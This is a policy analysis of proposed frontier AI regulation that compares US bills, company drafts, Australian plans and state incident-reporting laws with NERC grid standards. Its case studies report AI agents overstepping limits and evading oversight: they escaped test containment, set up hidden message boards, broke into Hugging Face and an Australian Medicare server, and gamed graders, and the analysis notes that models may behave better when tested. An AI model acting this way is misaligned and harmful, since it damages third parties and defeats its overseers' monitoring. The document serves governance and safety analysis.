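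The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organizations" to check developers' compliance, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits.

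The Under Secretary would have 180 days to complete each of three sets of rules, covering the minimum content of developers' frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and what counts as a substantial modification of a model. This is a demanding schedule for an office that does not exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions section. Even FERC, which could draw on NERC's experience, needed nearly two years to put the first binding grid standards into effect.

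Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft based on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion.

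The draft would let the government stop a model only if it is foreseeable that the model could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model.

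This is much narrower than the agency with immediate blocking power that Axios attributed to Amodei in July. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the restriction, because it disabled two models under government pressure in June. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but a judge who needed several weeks to understand the evidence might act too late. On the grid, a penalty can take effect before a court considers it.

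Australia would put enforcement in the hands of a new government regulator. On November 10, 2026, its government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have six duties:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment
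- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the regulator technical advice. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not set their size, the threshold for coverage or a starting date. The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website. Like the grid rules, Australia's plan has binding duties and penalties, but it gives no industry body a formal role in drafting the rules. The plan could affect American developers before Congress passes a law, since they would have to comply or leave the Australian market.

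### Using the grid connection itself

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed that FERC attach security conditions to data centers' grid connections. This would let FERC influence AI developers through its existing role in the electricity system, without creating an AI equivalent of NERC.

A large training site needs a great deal of electricity and may wait years for a grid connection, so its developer would have a strong reason to accept conditions in return for power. An inspector could check those conditions at a known address. They would work best for problems at the site, such as the theft of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

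Regulating a data center's grid connection is a poor way to control what happens after a model is released. A developer can train a model at one site and run it at hundreds of others, including sites abroad. It might also generate its own electricity. FERC would probably need authority beyond Section 215, because that law concerns the reliable operation of the grid, which the theft of model weights need not affect. The proposal keeps FERC but drops the industry standards body, and it covers only part of the safety problem.

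### The designs compared with NERC

| Design | Legal basis | Who must comply | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Penalties | Power to stop a release | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | Section 215 | Users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system | Industry drafters and voters, then NERC's board | FERC, which can approve or remand | Fines up to $1,584,648 per violation per day (2025) | No direct equivalent | Compulsory charges passed on to electricity users |
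| Covino | New statute | AI developers | Industry body | Government agency | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Thomas | New statute | Developers above 10^26 operations at first | Industry body | Supervising agency, which can also write its own rule | Fines, extra testing, suspension | Yes, if a model fails safety tests | Charge on computing providers |
| Google's FARO | New federal framework | Developers above 10^26 operations at first | FARO | Government agency with a veto | Not specified | Not specified | Industry |
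| Hassabis | Voluntary at first, then mandatory | Developers whose models reach set benchmarks | Standards body | Federal oversight, details open | Not specified | Yes, once the test is mandatory | Mostly industry |
| Bessent plan | Undecided | Undecided | Independent regulator with industry input | SEC's role unclear | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Private agreement | Nobody by law | Industry body | No government approval | Not set out | Not set out | Not set out |
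| OpenAI | New statute | Developers of the most capable models | Congress and CAISI | No separate private body | "Enforceable consequences", unspecified | No | Federal money for CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Developers above 10^26 operations | Under Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary, after public comment | Verifiers can lose their licenses | Not among the Under Secretary's listed functions | – |
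| Anthropic | Draft bill | Very large developers | Congress; developers write their own safety plans | Registered evaluators review developers | – | Only a federal judge, at Commerce's request | – |
| Australia | Planned statute | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Government | Government | "Significant", amounts undecided | Not announced | Not announced |

None of the AI plans includes anything like NERC's ballot, in which ten groups vote on each draft. This is understandable, because Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and only developers would be voting. Google, Hassabis and Thomas rely on independent board members to represent other interests. But hospitals and software firms that depend on AI models would have no guaranteed vote, whereas large and small electricity customers each have their own group in NERC's ballot, even if they don't always vote.

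The plans also differ over who has to prove what before a release. Suppose tests suggest that a new model might help an amateur attack a water system, but the evaluators disagree about how much. Hassabis's mandatory version would bar the developer from deploying the model until it passed. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release it and publish CAISI's concerns. Anthropic's would let the release go ahead unless the Commerce Department convinced a judge that the danger met the bill's high threshold. For irreversible harm, this difference probably matters more than whether the body resembles NERC or FINRA.

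### The state of federal legislation

The compulsory versions need a statute, and none was close to passing in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, had spent seven weeks revising a discussion draft, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They narrowed its limits on state law and clarified its auditing and reporting rules. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, then endorsed the bill.

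The November elections changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto.

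Trahan released an outline of a revised version on November 19, and she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. That month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write legislation.

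Much of the remaining dispute is about state laws. The July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). OpenAI prefers a single national rule that replaces state laws on the same frontier risks. The administration has tried to limit state laws without Congress through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

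If stronger state laws remain in force, someone will have to decide which ones are stronger. For example, a state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits, and a developer could reasonably argue either way. Section 215 is a partial model because it gives FERC 90 days to rule on conflicts between state actions and grid standards.

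## Can AI safety be written as standards that an auditor can check?

Nearly every proposal for an AI regulator assumes that someone can check whether a developer has complied. On the grid, an auditor can check the most important safety margin fairly easily by repeating the calculation behind it.

### Why an auditor can check the N-1 criterion

The N-1 criterion requires the rest of the grid to stay within its thermal and stability limits after the loss of any single component, according to *Electric Transmission 101*, a presentation by NERC lawyer David Cook.

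Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts. When the city draws 240 megawatts, each line carries 80, which is within its limit. But if one line fails, the other two must carry 120 megawatts each, and they overheat. The N-1 criterion therefore limits the city to 200 megawatts, although the three lines can carry 300 together. Anyone who knows the ratings and the demand will get the same answer about whether the grid meets the criterion.

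Version 5.1 of NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, which took effect in July 2023, requires planners to do a much larger version of this calculation every year. They build a computer model of their part of the grid and simulate the loss of single generators, lines and transformers at both high and low demand. They may focus on the losses they expect to be most severe, but they must record why they chose them. They must also vary their assumptions, such as future demand, to see whether the result changes.

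The system passes if it stays stable, nothing exceeds its rating and no cascade starts. With limited exceptions, only customers whom the failed equipment itself disconnects may lose power. If the system fails the test, the planners must write a plan to correct it. An auditor can ask for dated copies of the studies, which the planners must keep for three calendar years. Omitting the studies of single failures is a violation at the highest severity level.

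Even this standard does not require planners to prevent every dangerous failure. It lists "extreme events" such as wildfires, the loss of two power stations at once and a successful cyberattack. Planners must study the ones they expect to be worst, but if a simulation ends in a cascade, they only have to evaluate possible remedies. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) says that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts and that nobody can guarantee they will not happen. An auditor who checks N-1 studies can confirm that a particular margin exists, but not that the grid is safe.

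### What AI tests can establish

The nearest equivalent for AI would be to switch off one safeguard and see whether the others still prevent serious harm. Developers can do this and would probably learn a good deal, but the result covers only the attacks and situations the testers tried. For untested situations, frontier developers have nothing as reliable as the equations grid planners use to predict what happens when a line fails.

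AI failures also differ from grid failures. Unlike a tree that falls on a power line, an AI agent (a model that can act on its own by running code and using other software) may try another route when a safeguard blocks the first. Its developer therefore cannot assume that safeguards fail independently and at random.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on a setup with features OpenAI had designed, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, said in May 2026 that its results became unreliable for tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours. A standard that set a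 limit on a named test could be useless by the time FERC, or an AI equivalent, approved it.

Models can also work out that they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some of the agents had read the evaluation's paper and code and reasoned about how the grader worked. Many believed that a correct answer would not be enough, so they kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found one. They were wrong about the version of the grader that OpenAI used, and the extra attacks did not raise their scores. A model that recognizes a test could also behave better during it than in ordinary use, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

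Test results also depend heavily on the software around the model. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the infrastructure around it during the same evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. A standard would have to specify which setup counts. The public setup better reflects what customers will encounter, but developers often test models without those protections to learn what the models can do.

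Testing whether an AI agent can break into a computer system is itself dangerous, because the developer has to let it try. Grid planning has no equivalent danger, since a planner can simulate a hundred line failures without cutting off anyone's power.

### The grid's cybersecurity standards

Grid cybersecurity rules are also good evidence against these doubts. No simulation can show that a utility will withstand a determined hacker, yet FERC approved NERC's first binding cybersecurity standards in January 2008. They belong to the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) series, which also includes CIP-014, the substation standard.

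CIP-002 requires each company to rank the computer systems that help run the grid as high, medium or low impact. The ranking covers only equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A system's rank depends on how much damage its loss or misuse could do, so the company does not have to estimate how likely an attack is. Systems in the control centers that run large parts of the grid rank high, those at a power plant of 1,500 megawatts or more can rank medium, and most others rank low.

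The other standards set duties according to these ranks, covering staff training and background checks, network boundaries, physical access, software updates, suppliers, and plans for responding to an attack and recovering from it. Many of the duties are specific. For its more important systems, a company must check for new security updates at least every 35 days and cut off a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. The auditor asks for the records and checks a sample.

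Utility staff often complain that this system rewards paperwork. An auditor can confirm that a company reviewed an update on day 34, but not that it would stop an attacker. A company can be penalized for gaps in its records even if it is well defended, or pass with weak defenses because its records are complete. Assembling the evidence also leaves engineers less time for security work.

NERC tried to reduce the problem in a version of the standards that told companies to identify, assess and correct deficiencies in how they carried out many of their duties. A small lapse that a company found and fixed would then not count as a violation. FERC approved that version in 2013, but it thought this wording was too vague to enforce consistently and told NERC to change it. The paperwork complaint is hard to avoid because the more a standard leaves to a company's judgment, the harder it is for an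 auditor to tell whether the company broke it.

Still, the CIP standards show that a regulator can impose useful duties without a physical test of the result. An AI version could rank a developer's activities by the harm they might cause and require stricter controls for those that could cause the most. Testing an agent's hacking skills with its safeguards reduced would rank high, and testing a translation feature would rank low. The auditor would check the controls without deciding whether the model was safe.

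### Framework audits

The most widely supported form of AI standard so far is less demanding than CIP. The developer publishes a safety framework, and an outside auditor checks whether the developer followed it. The framework describes how the developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Google's proposal, the FRONTIER Act and the voluntary White House accord all rely on outside auditors in some way.

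Illinois became the first state to require such an audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates wanted audits in both laws, but the final versions left them out, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

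The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2028. The framework must cover ten subjects, among them the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The law addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

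The yearly audits also begin in 2028. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework section, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

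A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is small for such large companies. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The larger weakness is that the developer decides what to promise. A company that promises to have 50 outside experts attack every new model for two weeks violates its framework if only 40 turn up, but a company that promises "appropriate" testing can hardly violate its framework at all. Fining broken promises therefore gives companies a reason to make vague ones. NERC's tree standard avoids this problem because it sets the clearance distance in feet, and a utility cannot choose a shorter one.

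*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes between compliance (whether the developer followed its framework) and adequacy (whether the framework was good enough). ARI would have the federal government set minimum standards for adequacy that could rise over time but never fall. Accredited private firms might eventually take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

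For now, ARI would leave both jobs to government examiners because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers. Some examiners would supervise each developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, and others would test the models. ARI sensibly wants both, since tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test. Illinois has no such public examiners and will depend on private auditors from the start. MultiState estimates that those auditors have about a year and a half to build the expertise.

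### Required controls and safety cases

A control standard specifies what developers must do, as the CIP standards do for utilities. OpenAI adopted some rules of this kind for itself after the breach. It now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with access to software tools. The monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

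An auditor could check both rules without judging the model, the first by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitored tests and the second by looking at timestamps. But OpenAI can change its own rules at any time, so the rules would need legal force to bind it or anyone else.

Control standards go out of date easily as models change. Today's monitors depend on models reasoning in words that people or other software can follow. If later models reason another way, a standard that named this method would still require it, and companies would keep producing records of a safeguard that no longer worked. This is a serious objection, given how long NERC takes to revise a standard. Drafters could reduce the risk by specifying what a monitor must detect and leaving the method open.

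A safety case leaves more to the developer. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might argue that its test agents cannot reach outside systems, that monitors would notice within minutes if they did, and that staff could shut the agents down before they caused serious damage.

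This form suits a changing technology because the developer can use a new method as soon as it can justify doing so. But the reviewer needs roughly as much expertise as the person who wrote the argument, and can miss a weak step in a long document. Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, just as checklists can. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was already safe and had treated the work as a matter of documentation.

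EPRI, the research institute that tested the tree clearances, is planning templates for safety cases on AI that electric utilities use in their own operations. EPRI's *SAFERai* would collect separate evidence about an AI product and about how a particular utility has set it up, since a sound product can still be dangerous with the wrong permissions. Frontier developers could use the same distinction, given how much the behaviour of OpenAI's model depended on the software around it.

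None of these forms is enough on its own. Required controls seem best for hazards that people already understand, because the auditor has something definite to check. Safety cases are more useful where nobody yet knows which controls work. A framework audit adds the most when someone other than the developer has set the framework's minimum content.

### A draft standard for agents under test

Containing an agent during a test is a good subject for a control standard, because a breach is a definite event and companies already know some of the precautions. The illustrative draft below follows the format of a grid standard, but no standards body has proposed it.

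- Title: Containment of AI Agents Under Test
- Purpose: to keep agents within the systems that a test is meant to involve
- Applicability: frontier developers, for any test in which a model can run code or use other software tools
- Evidence retention: three calendar years

| Requirement | The developer's duty | Evidence | Risk factor | Severity of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Keep agents from reaching any system, or any other agent, outside the written limits of the test | Access logs and a register of known breaches | High | High if the agents stay within the company's own systems; Severe if they reach anyone else's |
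| R2 | Show before the test that agents would stay within the limits if any one safeguard failed | Dated results for each safeguard | High | Severe if the developer has no result for a safeguard it relies on |
| R3 | Monitor the agents throughout the test, and check the monitor by planting known misbehaviour | Monitoring logs matched against a list of all tests; detection rates | High | Lower if 5 percent or less of testing time goes unmonitored; Severe above 15 percent |
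| R4 | Pause the test within 30 minutes of an alert unless staff have shown that the alert is false | Timestamped record of each alert and decision | High | Moderate for a late pause; Severe for none |
| R5 | After a breach, restart only when a senior employee from outside the test team has reviewed the cause and any earlier warnings | Signed review | Medium | Severe if the test restarts without a review |

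R1 sets the result that matters, like the clearance distance in the tree standard. R2 is a version of the N-1 criterion. The other three are closer to the CIP standards.

### Applying the draft to the Hugging Face breach

In May 2026, during training runs at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who later needed it. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

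On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and extended their access over the next few days. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

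The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 19, OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network, where the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster the same day. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

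OpenAI would have violated R1 at the Severe level as soon as the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the May activity took place in training runs, and the draft covers only tests, so a developer could reasonably argue that nothing it saw that month was a violation. To cover those runs, the drafters would have to add training to the applicability section, a change they could easily miss without knowing the history.

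R2's likely effect is harder to judge. OpenAI had tested the agents' isolated environment, but the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. A single-failure (N-1) test does not require anyone to find such flaws in advance. A grid planner removes a line from the model without asking whether a tree or a storm will bring it down, and a tester could likewise assume that a safeguard had failed and check what protection remained. OpenAI now says it builds its network controls so that one compromised workload alone cannot open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. But in July the agents combined several flaws, and an N-1 test does not check what happens when two safeguards fail together.

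R3 gives the clearest result. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the breach. An auditor with the two lists could have found this gap beforehand, just as a utility inspector can find a branch too close to a line before it causes an outage. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for.

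R4 would have required OpenAI to stop the evaluation on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, because the alert was real. OpenAI's own new rule might not have done so, because it applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone could have underestimated the June activity and let the test continue. R4 removes this discretion but causes more interruptions. It also gives companies a reason to make their monitors less sensitive, since fewer alerts mean fewer pauses. R3 therefore requires the company to plant misbehaviour and record how much of it the monitor catches.

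R5 deals with the restart after July 5. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board, even though another team had seen an agent using it in May. A review of earlier warnings might have uncovered this, but only if someone had recorded the May observation where the reviewer could find it. FirstEnergy had a similar problem in 2003, when its control room operators discounted reports of trouble that neighbouring companies had phoned in.

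The draft therefore does fairly well against this breach, mostly because of R3 and R4. But it was written with hindsight, as the tree standard was after 2003, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. A shared standard would still be useful beyond one company, because Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests.

The draft also doesn't address why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one training run. The evaluation made the problem worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by OpenAI's models. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.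 An auditor could check whether that training took place, but would find it much harder to tell whether it worked.

### Should standards cover models or developers?

The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, so a standard that applied only upon release would not have covered it. The draft avoids this problem by covering the developer's tests whether or not the model is later released.

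Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the general case for regulating companies. Their rules would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing for it, exceeded a set amount, which they think would cover about five to ten American firms. This would also let a regulator examine dangers that are not tied to any one model, such as employees sabotaging safety systems or the theft of secret training methods.

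They mainly criticize the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which appears in most current laws and bills. No research shows that models become dangerous at that number. It began as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

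Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the computing it used to generate artificial training data. States could answer differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most convenient method. The Illinois General Assembly settled part of the counting problem by including later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model with the original training. The law's definition does not mention failed runs or artificial data.

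Most current rules combine a model threshold with a financial one. California, New York and Illinois all set the model threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The revenue test spares universities and small firms, but it could also spare a new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers. ARI uses $100 million in yearly spending on AI training as its financial test. That would catch such a company, but it would miss one that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

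Under the grid rules, NERC registers companies, and each standard specifies which of their lines, plants or computer systems it covers. An AI regulator could likewise register developers based on their spending and let each standard specify which activities it covers. A rule on model theft might cover every large model a company stores, while the containment rule would cover only agents that can use software tools.

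Any fixed compute threshold will still go out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. That is an eighth of the threshold, so developers could build equally capable models without being covered. Falling prices have the opposite effect, because they let more companies afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer at the frontier.

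In Illinois only the legislature can change the number, although a state agency must report every year from 2029 and can recommend updates. ARI would have the regulator review the number on a fixed schedule and, as Google and Thomas also propose, eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. ARI's approach seems better.

A capability threshold might look like OpenAI's monitoring rule, which applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of how much compute their training used. A regulator could likewise choose a reference model and replace it as frontier models improved. The regulator would still need a test to decide whether another model was equally capable, and a developer whose model was near the threshold would have a reason to make it look weaker than it was.

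## What incidents should AI developers report, to whom and how fast?

A yearly audit may reach a regulator many months after an incident at an AI developer. Several governments therefore also require incident reports, much as the FCC does for telephone outages. A break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful test of these rules, because it caused little damage but news of it took almost three months to reach the affected government.

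### The Medicare portal incident

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. The task was part of internal training and evaluation, and the model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

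On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got the server to run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events and the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

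OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of past agent activity that began after the Hugging Face breach. The company emailed the Australian government on September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

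The email went to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September 19.

OpenAI took 55 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. The Australian government then took nine more days to tell its own AI specialists. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting.

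### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
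- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. As in Illinois, the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

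New York's RAISE Act lists the same four kinds of incident but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department will have broad powers to write rules and enforce the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

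The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of incident. After an initial report, signatories commit to updating it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to filing a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

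| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
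| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable public authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Confidential reports; yearly public report from 2028 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
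| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki gives New York's 24-hour rule and the date its public reports start. The penalties come from a press release by the governor. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier text of the law allowed fines ten times as large.

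A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that fails to report an incident could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million in California. California's penalty section covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but that section sets no fine if they don't.

The California definition has a more serious gap. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident until someone died or was injured as a result, and by then the thieves might have had the model for months. Under the EU code, the developer would have to report the theft within five days.

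### When would OpenAI have had to report?

Suppose that each set of rules had applied to the Medicare incident, and that the clock started on August 12.

| Rules | Deadline for a report | Did the incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California | August 27 | Probably not |
| New York | August 15 | Probably not |
| EU code | August 17 | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Australia's plan | Not yet set | Very likely, as an agentic cyber incident |

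Nobody died or was injured, nobody accessed or altered the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied in California or New York. The agent got around the portal's controls, but nothing published so far suggests that it also deceived OpenAI. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference.

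California might also have learned of the incident through a second channel. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A careful developer might mention a break-in by one of its own agents in such a summary, but the law does not clearly require this, and the summary could arrive long after the event.

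Under the EU rules, the result depends on whether the incident counts as "serious". Services Australia rated the impact as low, but security specialists would normally take it seriously when an agent can run instructions on a government server without permission. The AI Act may also not cover this model, because it was experimental and the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market.

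Even a punctual report would have gone to Brussels, not to Services Australia. Neither the EU code nor the two state laws impose a general duty on developers to warn owners when an agent has entered their systems. The FCC's rules are better here because they require a telephone carrier to warn an affected 911 center directly within 30 minutes of discovering an outage. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would have had to warn Services Australia on August 12 about the hole in its portal.

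### What the American bills would add

Representative Trahan's November outline would expand the FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents to the Commerce Department, but it is too general to show whether the Medicare case would qualify.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would separately be required to report, within 72 hours, any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, according to Baker Botts. This would give the government a source other than the developer, which is valuable when a company is slow to admit a problem. Evaluators probably would not have had to report the Medicare incident, though, because the listed risks appear to be catastrophic ones.

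Baker Botts also points out that none of the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A duty to report only harm on that scale would not have covered any of them.

### Australia's review and its plan

In September the Australian government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare incident. On November 10 it published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

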